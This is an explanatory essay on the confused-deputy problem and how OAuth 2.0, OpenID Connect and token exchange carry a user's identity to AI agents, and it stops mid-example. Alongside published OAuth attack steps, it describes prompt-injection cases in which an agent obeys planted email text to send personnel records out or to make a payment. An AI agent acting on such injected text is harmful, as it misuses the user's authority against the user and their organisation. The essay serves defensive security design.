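# Passing a user's OpenID Connect identity to AI agents, and the confused-deputy problem

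## The confused deputy in 1988, and why it matters for AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as reading a mailbox, filing an expense claim or editing a personnel record. To act for a user, it needs access to the systems that hold their data. Companies usually provide this access through two protocols designed for web applications. OAuth 2.0 lets an application obtain limited access on a user's behalf, and OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth, lets the application verify who signed in. If the agent passes the user's identity to the services it calls, they can enforce that user's permissions. Otherwise, the agent may use its own authority to do something the user isn't allowed to do. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, after an accident with a compiler in the 1970s.

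Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may have what it asks for. A credential is something a party presents to prove its identity or permission, such as a password, a key or a signed OAuth token. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a function and its arguments ("fetch record 212"), and ordinary software around the model runs the function, attaching a credential if the service requires one. The model chooses its tool calls after reading all the text it is given, which includes emails and documents as well as the user's request. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where the model will read it, written so that the model treats it as an instruction.

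### A compiler with a licence

Norm Hardy described the accident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a three-page paper he called "a nearly true story". It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code, in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To permit this, they gave it a "home files license", which let a program write files in the directory where it was stored. SYSX also held the company's billing information, in a file called BILL.

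A user who had learned the name BILL gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The user was entitled to run the compiler, and naming an output file was an ordinary feature. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX, which contained BILL, so it opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output. Each check gave the correct result, but none tested whether the user had the right to write to BILL.

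Hardy considered and rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could block output outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could block output to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could block output to BILL, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added.

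Shrinking the compiler's rights would limit the damage but not prevent the attack. The compiler never needed access to BILL, so suppose its licence covered only STAT. BILL would then be safe, but Hardy noted that STAT needs protection too. A user could name STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler, which must be able to write there, would destroy the statistics. Alan Karp, a longtime researcher in this field, complained in a mailing-list thread, Miller's *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), that people working on agent safety keep missing this. In Karp's view, least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the rights its job requires, solves other problems and has nothing to do with confused deputies. He is right that it leaves the mechanism intact, but reducing the loss is still worthwhile. Karp also objected to making the deputy check its requesters' permissions itself,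 because merely knowing those permissions can breach policy or even the law, for instance the US health-privacy statute HIPAA.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its licence. It was supposed to use the licence when writing statistics and the user's authority when writing debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one to apply.

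*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a door that has no lock and opens when a worthy person walks up to it. File access on Unix works this way. A program supplies a file name but no credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on the rights the program already has.

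Tymshare tried to let programs choose which authority to use by adding a system call to "switch hats". With it, the compiler could open a file on the user's authority alone, and the request for BILL would then fail. This works for two sources of authority, but some Tymshare applications turned out to need more, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing. When Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

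### Joining the name to the right

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability for STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A user without a capability for BILL can't send output there by typing its name, because the compiler no longer opens files by name. The same arrangement protects STAT. Hardy's company, Key Logic, built an operating system called KeyKOS this way, and Hardy reported that its capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists.

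Karp's definition is "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Capabilities change this by requiring whoever designates the resource to supply the permission too.

A deputy that uses capabilities can still be confused. Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked fellow specialists for a proof that capabilities make confusion impossible. William Leslie answered that a deputy can keep its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one, which recreates the problem. Miller and colleagues had used their door example to warn of something similar, that a deputy that tries every key on its ring until one fits can still open the wrong door for the wrong person.

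*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) describes a more serious limit. It presents a small model programming language and defines when a program in it is free of these attacks. For every location the attacker wants to change, either the attacker's code must make no difference to what ends up there, or the attacker must have been able to write the same content directly.

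Capabilities meet this test when the attack depends on supplying a reference, as with BILL. They fail it when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker supplies only the value, as in an attack that feeds hostile text through a web server into a database. They also fail when the attacker only changes a condition that decides what the deputy writes. Capabilities alone stopped every attack only under restrictions that, according to the paper, make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking the origin of every value, including influence that passes through conditions, worked without such restrictions but made programs run more slowly.

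Anything an AI agent reads may change how it uses its legitimate access, so an attacker often doesn't need to give it the name of a resource the attacker isn't allowed to use.

### On whose behalf?

Most systems use access control lists (ACLs), which record who may do what to each resource, instead of capabilities. In *ACLs don't* (2009), Tyler Close argued that this model cannot make correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two principals (parties to which a system attributes requests). The information needed for the decision gets lost as messages pass between parties. When the compiler asks for BILL, the operating system can look up the compiler's rights, but the request no longer shows that the user chose the file.

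Close (2009) worked the argument through on a web-standards mailing list that June. The subject was CORS, a scheme that lets a page from one website send requests to another, labelled with the site they came from. Imagine a photo site and a printing site that both keep files with the same storage service:

1. The photo site asks the printing site for a new print job.
2. The printing site replies with the address of an empty file, to which it has given the photo site write access.
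3. The photo site tells the storage service to copy photo 123 to that address.

A dishonest printing site could instead reply with the address of photo 456, another picture belonging to the photo site. The photo site then sends the same kind of copy command as before. The storage service confirms that the photo site has permission to write to photo 456, so the copy goes through and overwrites one of the user's pictures with another.

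Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML specification, was unpersuaded. He blamed the fault on "trusting potentially hostile external input", and Close asked what validation the photo site should have done (Close, 2009). Nearly a year later Hickson (2010) still held that confused deputies arise under CORS only when developers misuse it, for example by sharing identifiers between sites without checking them. A careful photo site could compare each incoming address with its own list of photos. That repair requires the deputy to recognise every name it should refuse, and Hardy had already rejected it for the compiler. Close instead proposed an unguessable web address that itself carries the permission. The messages keep the same format and the photo site needs no extra check, since a printing site that has never received the address of photo 456 cannot send it back.

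*Authorizing Applications in Singularity* (Wobber, Yumerefendi and colleagues, 2007) offers a better answer to Close's paper, though it appeared two years earlier. It describes an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research whose access lists match whole chains of principals. The entry `login@ted + app` admits Ted when he has signed in through the login program and is running a particular application. If program A delegates to program B, the service receives a request from "A+B". An access list can therefore take into account whom a request is made for, provided the system preserves the chain. Close's criticism applies fully to the common kind of list, which covers only the immediate caller.

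Even the longer name would not have protected Hardy's statistics file. STAT's access list has to admit the compiler no matter who runs it, so the write is still allowed when a user names STAT as the debugging file. According to Wobber and colleagues, naming the chain has a different advantage over passing plain capabilities. A capability can pass from one program to another without the service or the original holder seeing the route, and a malicious program along the way may have misrepresented what the capability was for.

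### Maya and the company's agent

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. Maya manages a department in a company with 10,000 personnel records, and she is allowed to read 40 of them. The company runs an agent that answers staff questions and handles routine paperwork. The agent uses its own account on the personnel system, and that account can read all 10,000 records because the agent serves everyone, including the personnel office.

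Maya may get the agent to use its wider authority. She asks for a table of salaries across the company, perhaps with no idea that she is overstepping. The agent makes the tool call with its own account, the personnel system finds that the account may read everything, and Maya receives 9,960 records that she has no right to see. This is Hardy's compiler again. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses almost the same case, a user who types "show me all employee salaries", and gives a formal condition for it. Let R be the set of pairs (party, resource) for which access is permitted. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource such that

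(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task.

An outsider may also steer the agent into using Maya's authority. Suppose the company has dealt with the salary request, so the agent can now read only Maya's 40 records when it works for her. The agent also reads her email, and a stranger sends her a message telling it to collect her team's records and send them to an outside address. If the agent complies, the personnel system receives requests for records that Maya may read and correctly grants them. The condition above does not catch this, because the authenticated user has permission.

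*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy broadly enough to cover this case: a party U lacks a privilege, a deputy D has it, U sends D a request, and D exercises the privilege as a consequence. If U is the stranger and the request is the email, all four conditions hold.

If a request identifies Maya as the user, the personnel system can apply her limit of 40 records and refuse to return the company-wide salary table. That limit doesn't stop the stranger, who wants exactly the records Maya is allowed to see. If the agent still has its original account when the stranger's email arrives, the stranger could get all 10,000 records.

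Web browsers were vulnerable to a version of the stranger's attack long before agents were. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* explains that a browser automatically attaches a user's cookies, the small files that keep the user signed in, to each request to the site that set them, even if another web page prompted the request. A hostile page can therefore trigger actions under the user's authority. To prevent this, sites began requiring an unguessable secret with each sensitive form, which the hostile page could not supply.

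That defence relies on separating the site's own form from the attacker's, but an agent combines its sources into one body of text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this as one of the ways agents recreate Hardy's problem, and describes three differences from the original. First, the decision comes from a model whose behaviour is probabilistic and depends on its prompt. Second, authority passes along a chain of people, agents and services. Third, the hostile request arrives as content inside a document, an email or tool output, whereas Hardy's user had to make an explicit request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally do not train models to question a user's authority when a prompt comes in.

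The same paper on authorisation architectures describes one such failure. A user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the task to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of the chain can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that a sentence in an email triggered the payment.

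## 2012 to 2014: how OAuth grants access and OpenID Connect identifies the user

The personnel system can limit Maya to her 40 records only if the agent's request identifies her as the user it is acting for. The crudest way to do this is for Maya to give the agent her password so it can log in as her, but the agent then has all of her access for as long as the password is valid. OAuth 2.0 replaces the password with a token that grants less access and expires. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards in a numbered series called RFCs, released OAuth 2.0 in October 2012 as RFC 6749.

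That version still let applications collect passwords through an option called the password grant. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) now forbids this option because it trains users to type passwords outside the login page and fits badly with two-factor sign-in. RFC 9700 is the IETF's main security guidance for OAuth.

OAuth calls Maya the resource owner. The agent application is the client, which asks for access. The personnel system is the resource server, which holds the records. An authorisation server signs Maya in, obtains her consent and issues an access token, a credential that permits certain requests to the personnel system.

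None of this identifies Maya to the agent. The *OpenID Connect Implicit Client Implementer's Guide 1.0* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes plain OAuth as "incapable of providing information about the authentication of an End-User". OpenID Connect, completed in February 2014, adds a second token, the ID token, which identifies the signed-in user to the client. An authorisation server that issues ID tokens is also an identity provider.

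Maya's company has registered the agent with its authorisation server. Some servers also let applications register themselves. Because the agent runs on the company's own machines, it can keep a secret or a private key to prove its identity. In OAuth, such an application is called a confidential client. A phone app is usually a public client, because anyone who downloads it could extract a secret stored inside.

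### Maya signs in

The usual procedure is the authorisation-code flow:

1. Maya opens the agent in her browser and chooses to sign in. The agent generates three random values, called the state, the nonce and the PKCE verifier, and stores them in a session tied to her browser.
2. The agent redirects her browser to the authorisation server. The request includes the state, the nonce and a hash of the verifier.
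3. Maya signs in on the authorisation server's own page, so the agent never sees her password.
4. The authorisation server asks whether the agent may read personnel records for her, and she agrees. If she has agreed before, it may skip the question.
5. The authorisation server redirects her browser back to the agent, adding an authorisation code and the state.
6. The agent checks the state against its stored copy. It then sends the code directly to the authorisation server's token endpoint, the address that issues tokens, along with the verifier and proof of its own identity.
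7. The authorisation server checks all of these and returns an ID token, an access token and sometimes a refresh token.
8. The agent checks the ID token, and attaches the access token to its calls to the personnel system.

The request in step 2 looks like this, with shortened values and without the https prefix that real addresses need:

```
login.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=staff-agent
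  &redirect_uri=agent.example/callback
  &scope=openid records.read
  &state=Zk81vQ
  &nonce=p7Xw2c
  &code_challenge=[hash of the verifier]
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

Sending a code through the browser in step 5 is safer than sending the access token itself. Addresses end up in browser histories, and browsers can pass them on to other sites when a page loads an outside image or the user follows a link. A stolen access token works immediately, while a stolen code works only once and the authorisation server can demand further proof before accepting it. An older option, the implicit grant, sends the access token through the browser, so Lodderstedt and colleagues advise clients against it.

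### What each value binds

| Value | What it ties together | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | The code and one registered application | One application redeems a code meant for another |
| `redirect_uri` | The reply and an address registered for that application | Maya's browser delivers her code to an attacker |
| `scope` | The access token and the permissions Maya approved | The agent receives more access than it needs |
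| `state` | The reply and the browser session that began the sign-in | An attacker plants a code for another account in Maya's session |
| `nonce` | The ID token and that same session | An attacker reuses an ID token from an earlier sign-in |
| PKCE verifier | The code and the client session that requested it | An attacker redeems a stolen code |

The authorisation server needs to check that the redirect address exactly matches one the client registered. Some servers let clients register patterns such as `*.agent.example/*` to cover every subdomain. If a server lets the asterisk stand for any characters, `evil.example/.agent.example/` also matches. An attacker can then send Maya a link that starts a sign-in with the agent's real `client_id` and that address. She sees her company's genuine login page, but after she signs in, the server sends her code to the attacker. Lodderstedt and colleagues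 require the server to compare the whole address character by character, except for the port number when an app listens on the user's own computer.

The state guards against the opposite trick, in which the attacker gives Maya a code. The attacker begins signing in, stops before the agent receives the reply, and gets Maya's browser to open the return address with the attacker's code in it. An agent that doesn't check the state will connect Maya's session to the attacker's account. On sites where people can link an outside login to an existing account, the attacker can then use that login to enter the victim's account. Homakov (2012) called this the most common vulnerability in OAuth 2.0's code flow in *One access_token to rule them all*.

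An attacker who has stolen Maya's unused code may not be able to redeem it directly, because the authorisation server expects the agent's secret as well. The attacker can get the agent to supply the secret:

1. The attacker starts an ordinary sign-in to the agent from another computer.
2. When the authorisation server replies, the attacker replaces the new code with Maya's.
3. The agent sends Maya's code to the authorisation server with its own valid secret.
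4. The authorisation server recognises the agent and issues tokens for Maya, which the agent attaches to the attacker's session.

This attack, called authorisation code injection, makes the agent a confused deputy during sign-in, because the agent uses its secret to redeem the code for an attacker who could not have redeemed it alone.

PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange, stops it. The value in the sign-in request is

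code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier)),

and the authorisation server stores it with the code. Someone who reads the challenge cannot work back to the verifier. When the agent submits Maya's stolen code from the attacker's session, it sends that session's verifier, which doesn't match the challenge stored with Maya's code, and the server refuses.

Checking the nonce can catch the same substitution, because the ID token issued for Maya's code contains the nonce from her sign-in and the attacker's session has a different one. The agent must check it before using any of the tokens. The check doesn't protect a public client's codes, since a thief can redeem those at the token endpoint without involving the client. RFC 9700 requires PKCE for public clients and recommends it for confidential ones. It also requires authorisation servers to reject a verifier when the original request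 had no challenge, because otherwise an attacker could disable PKCE by deleting the challenge.

PKCE shows that the same client session started and finished the exchange, but not that the same person did. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a draft extension of RFC 9700, describes an attack that exploits this. Some clients put an identifier for the user's session inside the state, for instance because a phone app opens the sign-in page in a separate browser that has no session with the client. An attacker starts a sign-in at such a client and sends the link to Maya. She opens it and approves the request, or isn't asked because she consented earlier. Every PKCE check passes, and the client stores Maya's tokens under the attacker's account. To prevent this, the client has to confirm that the user who finishes the sign-in is the one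 who began it, if necessary by asking that user to sign in again.

### The 2012 flaw: access tokens as proof of login

Before OpenID Connect was ready, many sites built login buttons from OAuth alone. A site would obtain an access token from a provider such as Facebook, use it to fetch the user's profile, and log the browser in as the person in the profile. Homakov described how a dishonest site could exploit this. Suppose an attacker runs a site with funny pictures:

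1. The victim signs in to the picture site through Facebook and shares only a basic profile. The site receives an access token.
2. The attacker visits another site that uses Facebook login and begins signing in.
3. The attacker replaces the token in Facebook's reply with the victim's.
4. The other site fetches the profile with that token, finds the victim's user number, and logs the attacker in as the victim.

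Checking the `state` parameter doesn't help, because the attacker did start this sign-in. Facebook has no reason to refuse the profile request either, because the token permits reading the profile and, as a bearer token, works for whoever presents it. The other site can give access to any of its users' accounts, and it gives the attacker access to one based on a token that should only have allowed reading a profile.

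John Bradley, one of the designers of OpenID Connect, had written publicly about the problem in January 2012, as he noted in a comment under Homakov's post. In June, Rui Wang, Yuchen Zhou and Shuo Chen of Microsoft Research reported it to Facebook and the IETF's OAuth mailing list. They had exploited it to get into accounts at Soluto and Givit, two services with Windows 8 apps. Nat Sakimura, chairman of the OpenID Foundation, replied that the developer Nov Matake had already logged in to well-known iPhone apps this way and had warned companies including Facebook and Apple in February. Sakimura added that patching an app was not enough, because an attacker could keep running the old version. The service also had to block that version, which would lock out every customer who hadn't updated.

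Richer (2012), *Report an authentication issue*, a reply in the same thread, preserves their messages. Justin Richer attributed the mistake to applications "confusing authorization to call an API with authentication of the session". (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) An application's ability to fetch Maya's profile shows that somebody once obtained a token for her account, but not that she is at the keyboard now. Brady, in *OAuth is Not Authentication*, points out that no person may have been involved at all, because a machine can also obtain an access token for itself.

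Using codes did not fully prevent the attack. According to Bradley's comments, many phone apps redeemed codes without identifying themselves, so an attacker could swap codes as easily as tokens. The working group changed the thirtieth draft of OAuth 2.0 to make clients send their `client_id` with the code, so the authorisation server could check which client had requested it.

Access tokens needed a different fix, so the app makers Matake had warned used Facebook-specific features, such as an undocumented address that showed which application a token had been issued to. An application could then reject a token issued to another application. OpenID Connect standardized this check by putting the intended recipient's name inside the signed ID token.

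### Maya's two tokens

An ID token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a small set of named values called claims with a digital signature attached. Access tokens have no fixed format. Some are random strings that the resource server has to look up, but many are JWTs too. Decoded, Maya's ID token might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "maya-7291",
  "aud": "staff-agent",
  "nonce": "p7Xw2c",
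  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796637600
}
```

Her access token might contain these:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "maya-7291",
  "aud": "hr.example",
  "client_id": "staff-agent",
  "scope": "records.read",
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796637600
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the issuer, `sub` the user, and `aud` the audience, meaning the party that should accept the token. The last two claims give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970. Both tokens last an hour.

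The agent makes five checks before it treats the ID token as proof that Maya has signed in:

- The signature verifies with the issuer's public key, so nobody has altered the claims.
- `iss` is the authorisation server to which the agent sent her.
- `aud` is the agent's own `client_id`.
- `exp` has not passed.
- `nonce` equals the value stored in her browser session.

The audience check defeats the 2012 attack. If the picture site presents an ID token it received for a victim to another site, that site finds the picture site's `client_id` in `aud` and rejects the token. The picture site can't change `aud` without invalidating the signature. When an ID token and an access token return through the browser together, the ID token also contains a hash of the access token, so an attacker can't replace only one of them.

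The personnel system checks the access token's signature, issuer, expiry and audience, and whether the scope covers the request. It must also apply the limits on Maya's own access, because the scope `records.read` only limits what the agent may do for her and gives her no new rights. If the personnel system checks the scope but ignores `sub`, the confused-deputy problem returns, because the agent can use Maya's token to read all 10,000 records.

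The ID token is unsuitable for authorising requests to the personnel system, though developers are sometimes tempted to use it because it also identifies Maya and has a valid signature. It has no scope, so it doesn't show what she allowed the agent to do. Its audience is the agent, so the personnel system could accept it only by accepting tokens meant for other recipients. Any other service that received a copy from the agent could then replay it to the personnel system and read her records, which would recreate the 2012 flaw at the API.

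This division of labour confused people from the beginning. In the mailing-list thread, Adam Lewis of Motorola Solutions described a phone app through which police officers watch video from a server. The server needed to know who the officer was, but OpenID Connect gave the ID token to the app. Lewis asked why an access token that listed the user, the audience and the expiry time would not be enough. It is enough for the video server, because the token has the server as its audience and the server can read the officer's identity from it, much as the personnel system reads Maya's.

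Richer allowed that an application may send an ID token to a resource server for its own purposes, and OpenID Connect's session management does something similar. Neither is the same as accepting the token as permission to read records. If the personnel system must call a payroll service for Maya, it needs a token addressed to payroll, which it can get through token exchange, a later addition to OAuth.

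### Working while Maya is away

Maya's access token expires after an hour, but she may want the agent to check overnight for new leave requests. A refresh token lets the agent get new access tokens from the authorisation server without involving her. Each access token can therefore be short-lived and narrow in scope, which limits the damage if one leaks.

The refresh token is a more attractive target because it represents everything Maya granted to the agent. Lodderstedt and colleagues require authorisation servers to weigh the risk before issuing one, and to tie it to the scopes and resource servers that the user approved. A confidential client must prove its identity whenever it uses the token. For public clients, the server can bind the token to a cryptographic key, or issue a new refresh token at every use and cancel the old one. With replacement, if a thief and the real application both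 use a stolen token, one of them will eventually present a cancelled copy. The server cannot tell which one is the thief, so it revokes the current token and the user has to sign in again.

RFC 9700 allows authorisation servers to revoke refresh tokens when the user logs out or changes a password, but doesn't require it. Servers should also let tokens expire after a period without use, but an agent that runs every night will never reach that limit. The agent may therefore still have access months after Maya logs out.

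### What a scope leaves out

Suppose Maya asks the agent to write a leave letter for one member of her team. The agent needs to read record 212 once, but a token with the scope `records.read` lets it read any of her 40 records, any number of times, until the token expires. The scope names a kind of access but doesn't specify the record, the purpose or the amount.

The company could define narrower scopes, but one for each record would mean 10,000 of them, and a list of names is a poor way to express a spending limit. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend restricting tokens to particular resources and actions. Besides scopes, they point to a newer parameter, `authorization_details`, which holds structured data:

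```
{
  "type": "personnel_record",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "212"
}
```

A payment service could use the same parameter to specify a payee and a maximum sum. This mostly settles which record and what amount the token covers, if someone knows them when the agent requests it. A conventional application can often supply these details because its programmer decided in advance what it would do. An agent may discover which records it needs only after reading several others. The company then has to choose between interrupting Maya repeatedly and approving broader access.

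The purpose of the request is even harder to check, because the personnel system has no way to determine why the agent is requesting record 212. The system could require the agent to state its purpose in a field, but text that can mislead the agent about its task can also mislead it about what to enter there.

### The rules since 2025

RFC 9700 appeared in January 2025, more than twelve years after OAuth 2.0. Its rules on exact redirect addresses, PKCE, and the implicit and password grants mostly respond to attacks researchers had seen against real systems. OAuth 2.1, then still a draft revision of the protocol, is meant to incorporate them.

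The guidance also addresses a change in how people use OAuth. The original design assumed that a programmer knew the addresses of the authorisation server and resource server when writing the client, but many clients now get them while running. For example, an email program connects to whichever provider the user names, and an attacker may trick it into connecting to a counterfeit service. The program then sends the counterfeit service a valid access token, which the attacker uses at the real service.

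Audience restriction can prevent this. The client tells the authorisation server the exact address it intends to call, and the authorisation server writes that address into the token's `aud` field. If the attacker forwards the token to the real service, that service rejects it because `aud` contains the counterfeit service's address. Lodderstedt and colleagues want every resource server to check this field on every request. They considered having clients check where it is safe to send a token, but thought this would probably fail because studies had found that many clients don't even check the `state` parameter properly.

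They also recommend tokens that work only for a particular sender. The client holds a private key and proves this with each request, either when it opens the encrypted connection (mutual TLS) or by signing a short proof (DPoP). A thief who copies the token but not the key can't use the token. This doesn't help against the stranger who emails Maya's agent, because the agent holds both the token and the key and makes the request itself.

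RFC 9700 lists five types of attacker: those who can run hostile websites, control the network, read sign-in requests, read the replies, or obtain access tokens. The list doesn't include anyone who can change an honest client's decisions by writing text for it to read, so an agent that follows every rule in the document may still be open to prompt injection.

### Audience injection

As RFC 9700 neared publication, its authors and others in the field already knew of an attack it did not cover. Tim Würtele, Pedram Hosseyni and Ralf Küsters at the University of Stuttgart had found it in 2024 while formally analysing OpenID Federation, a specification for establishing trust between organisations. They reported it privately on 20 September.

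The attack concerns how a client proves its own identity to an authorisation server. The client can sign a short JWT instead of sending a secret. The JWT's `iss` and `sub` claims contain the client's `client_id`, and `aud` identifies the authorisation server. Several standards allowed or encouraged clients to use the address of the server's token endpoint as the audience. A client usually learns that address from settings the authorisation server publishes, and a hostile server can publish any address.

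Imagine that Maya's agent also works with a supplier whose authorisation server, `evil.example`, is in an attacker's hands. Würtele and colleagues describe the steps, which in this setting run as follows:

1. The hostile server registers the agent under the same `client_id` that it has at `login.example`. This is easy, because a `client_id` is not a secret. The agent uses the same private key with both servers.
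2. The hostile server publishes `login.example/token` as its own token endpoint.
3. The agent contacts the hostile server at some other endpoint that requires proof of identity, such as the one for cancelling tokens. It signs a JWT with `login.example/token` as the audience and sends it to `evil.example`.
4. The attacker forwards the JWT to `login.example`, which finds a valid signature, a familiar `client_id` and its own address, and accepts the attacker as the agent.

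Step 3 needs the other endpoint because a request to the published token endpoint would go straight to `login.example`, and the attacker would never see the JWT.

The attacker can now request access tokens as the agent. If the agent's account can still read all 10,000 personnel records, so can the attacker. The attacker can also start a sign-in that Maya believes is the agent's and receive her access token. DPoP doesn't prevent this, because the attacker impersonates the agent from the start and can bind the token to a key the attacker chooses.

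The attack works only if the client uses at least two authorisation servers, with the same key and `client_id` at both, and one of them is hostile. In open banking, where the standards bodies worried most about the attack, the attacker would have had to register a bank or take one over, according to Jones's *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (2026). The entry for *CVE-2025-27370* in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium, at 6.9 out of 10. When the OpenID Foundation published its *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* (2025) on 25 February, it did not know of anyone having used the attack. An agent that connects to many services chosen by its users meets the conditions more easily than a bank does.

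Mike Jones, who helped coordinate the response, said the specification authors considered three repairs. The first was to make the audience the exact endpoint that receives the JWT, but this gives one server several names and may fail where servers share an endpoint. The second was to add a new claim, which would have meant changing all the software involved. They chose the third, which was to use the issuer identifier as the audience. This is a single address that names the authorisation server as a whole. A client can validate it when it fetches the server's settings, but it cannot directly validate the other addresses listed there.

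Software makers began shipping fixes in December 2024. The following January, the OAuth working group decided not to delay RFC 9700 to cover the problem. The formal correction, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), requires the client to use the issuer identifier as the only audience and the authorisation server to reject anything else. In May 2026 Jones conceded that a change they had meant to make quickly had taken 20 months. He later announced the correction's publication as RFC 10070 in a post on Musings on Digital Identity.

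Some existing authorisation servers may refuse a client updated to the new standard, though Jones and colleagues expect it to work with both old and new servers. Würtele and colleagues report that these servers accept only their token endpoint as the audience. For such cases they recommend a separate key for each authorisation server, so that a JWT signed for one is useless at another.

A client can also use a JWT as a signed statement about a user to obtain an access token. RFC 10070 still lets that JWT name the token endpoint as its audience. The working group chose in March 2025 to keep allowing this, to avoid disrupting existing systems. The Stuttgart researchers consider a similar attack possible there, though it needs further assumptions.

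## 2020: carrying the user's identity to the next service

When Maya signed in to the agent directly, the agent could ask for a token addressed to the personnel system. Now suppose the company puts the agent behind a staff portal. Maya signs in to the portal and asks for a leave letter for the employee in record 212. The portal passes her request to the agent with an access token whose audience is `agent.example`, because the portal is calling the agent. To fetch the record, the agent has to call the personnel system, which should accept only tokens addressed to `hr.example`.

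The agent could make that call with its own account, forward Maya's token unchanged, or trade her token for a new one.

### The agent's account, Maya's token or a new one

The easiest option is for the agent to use its own account. It authenticates to the authorisation server as itself, without involving a user, and receives a token that identifies only the agent. In Microsoft's Entra ID, a sign-in service used by many companies, an application that holds the `Files.Read.All` permission on a user's behalf can read only the files that user can open, but one that holds it in its own right can read any file in the organisation. Similarly, the agent's account has access to all 10,000 personnel records, whoever is asking.

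The agent could add Maya's name to the request as an ordinary field, but the personnel system could not verify it. The agent can write any name in that field, and a prompt injection might change the name it writes.

An application's own account is appropriate for jobs with no signed-in user, such as backups. Shared credentials are also common among agents. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (fixed secrets that identify an application), and only 21.9% treat an agent as a separate identity.

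Forwarding the portal's token keeps Maya's identity in the request, but the token has the wrong audience, so a personnel system that checks `aud` will reject it. If the company turns off that check, a compromised expenses tool could use the token it holds for Maya to read her 40 records. Microsoft warns developers against sending such a token anywhere but its intended audience, and the Model Context Protocol, a later standard for connecting agents to tools, bans the practice. Forwarding also leaves the agent out of the personnel system's logs, because the token's `client_id` is still the portal's.

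The third design became an IETF standard, RFC 8693, in January 2020. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a client exchanges one token for another that suits the next call at the authorisation server. It uses OAuth's existing token endpoint, whereas the older WS-Trust standard used XML messages.

### An exchange, field by field

The agent sends this request and proves its own identity as it would during a sign-in:

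```
POST login.example/token

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=[the token the portal sent for Maya]
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=[a token that identifies the agent]
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience=hr.example
scope=records.read
```

- `grant_type` marks the request as a token exchange.
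- `subject_token` represents the party for whom the agent is making the request, here Maya. Every exchange needs one.
- `actor_token` represents the party that will use the new token, here the agent. It is optional.
- The two fields ending in `_type` give the kind of token in each case.
- `audience` names the service where the agent will use the new token. A client that knows only the service's address can put that in a field called `resource` instead.
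- `scope` lists the permissions the agent wants there.

RFC 8693 lets each deployment decide whether clients must prove their identity. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who steals one of Maya's tokens can exchange it for other tokens.

A client may list several audiences and several scopes in one exchange, but it then asks for every scope at every service. If the agent requests `records.read` and `payslips.read` at both the personnel system and payroll, it asks for four combinations when it probably needs two. The authorisation server can refuse such a request with the error `invalid_target`. The agent can avoid requesting the extra combinations by making a separate exchange for each service.

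If the server agrees, it returns:

```
{
  "access_token": "[the new token]",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 60,
  "scope": "records.read",
  "issued_token_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token"
}
```

The first field is called `access_token` for historical reasons and can hold other kinds of token, so `issued_token_type` gives the actual kind. `token_type` specifies how the agent should present the token, here as a bearer token. The 60-second lifetime comes from an example in the RFC. The server must include `scope` if the granted scope differs from the one the agent requested.

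The exchange leaves Maya's original token valid and creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If the authorisation server revokes the first when she logs out, the second may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on the revocation. A one-minute lifetime keeps that period short. Servers don't normally issue a refresh token with the second token, though the RFC allows one for work that continues after the user has left.

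### Maya as subject, the agent as actor

Decoded, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "maya-7291",
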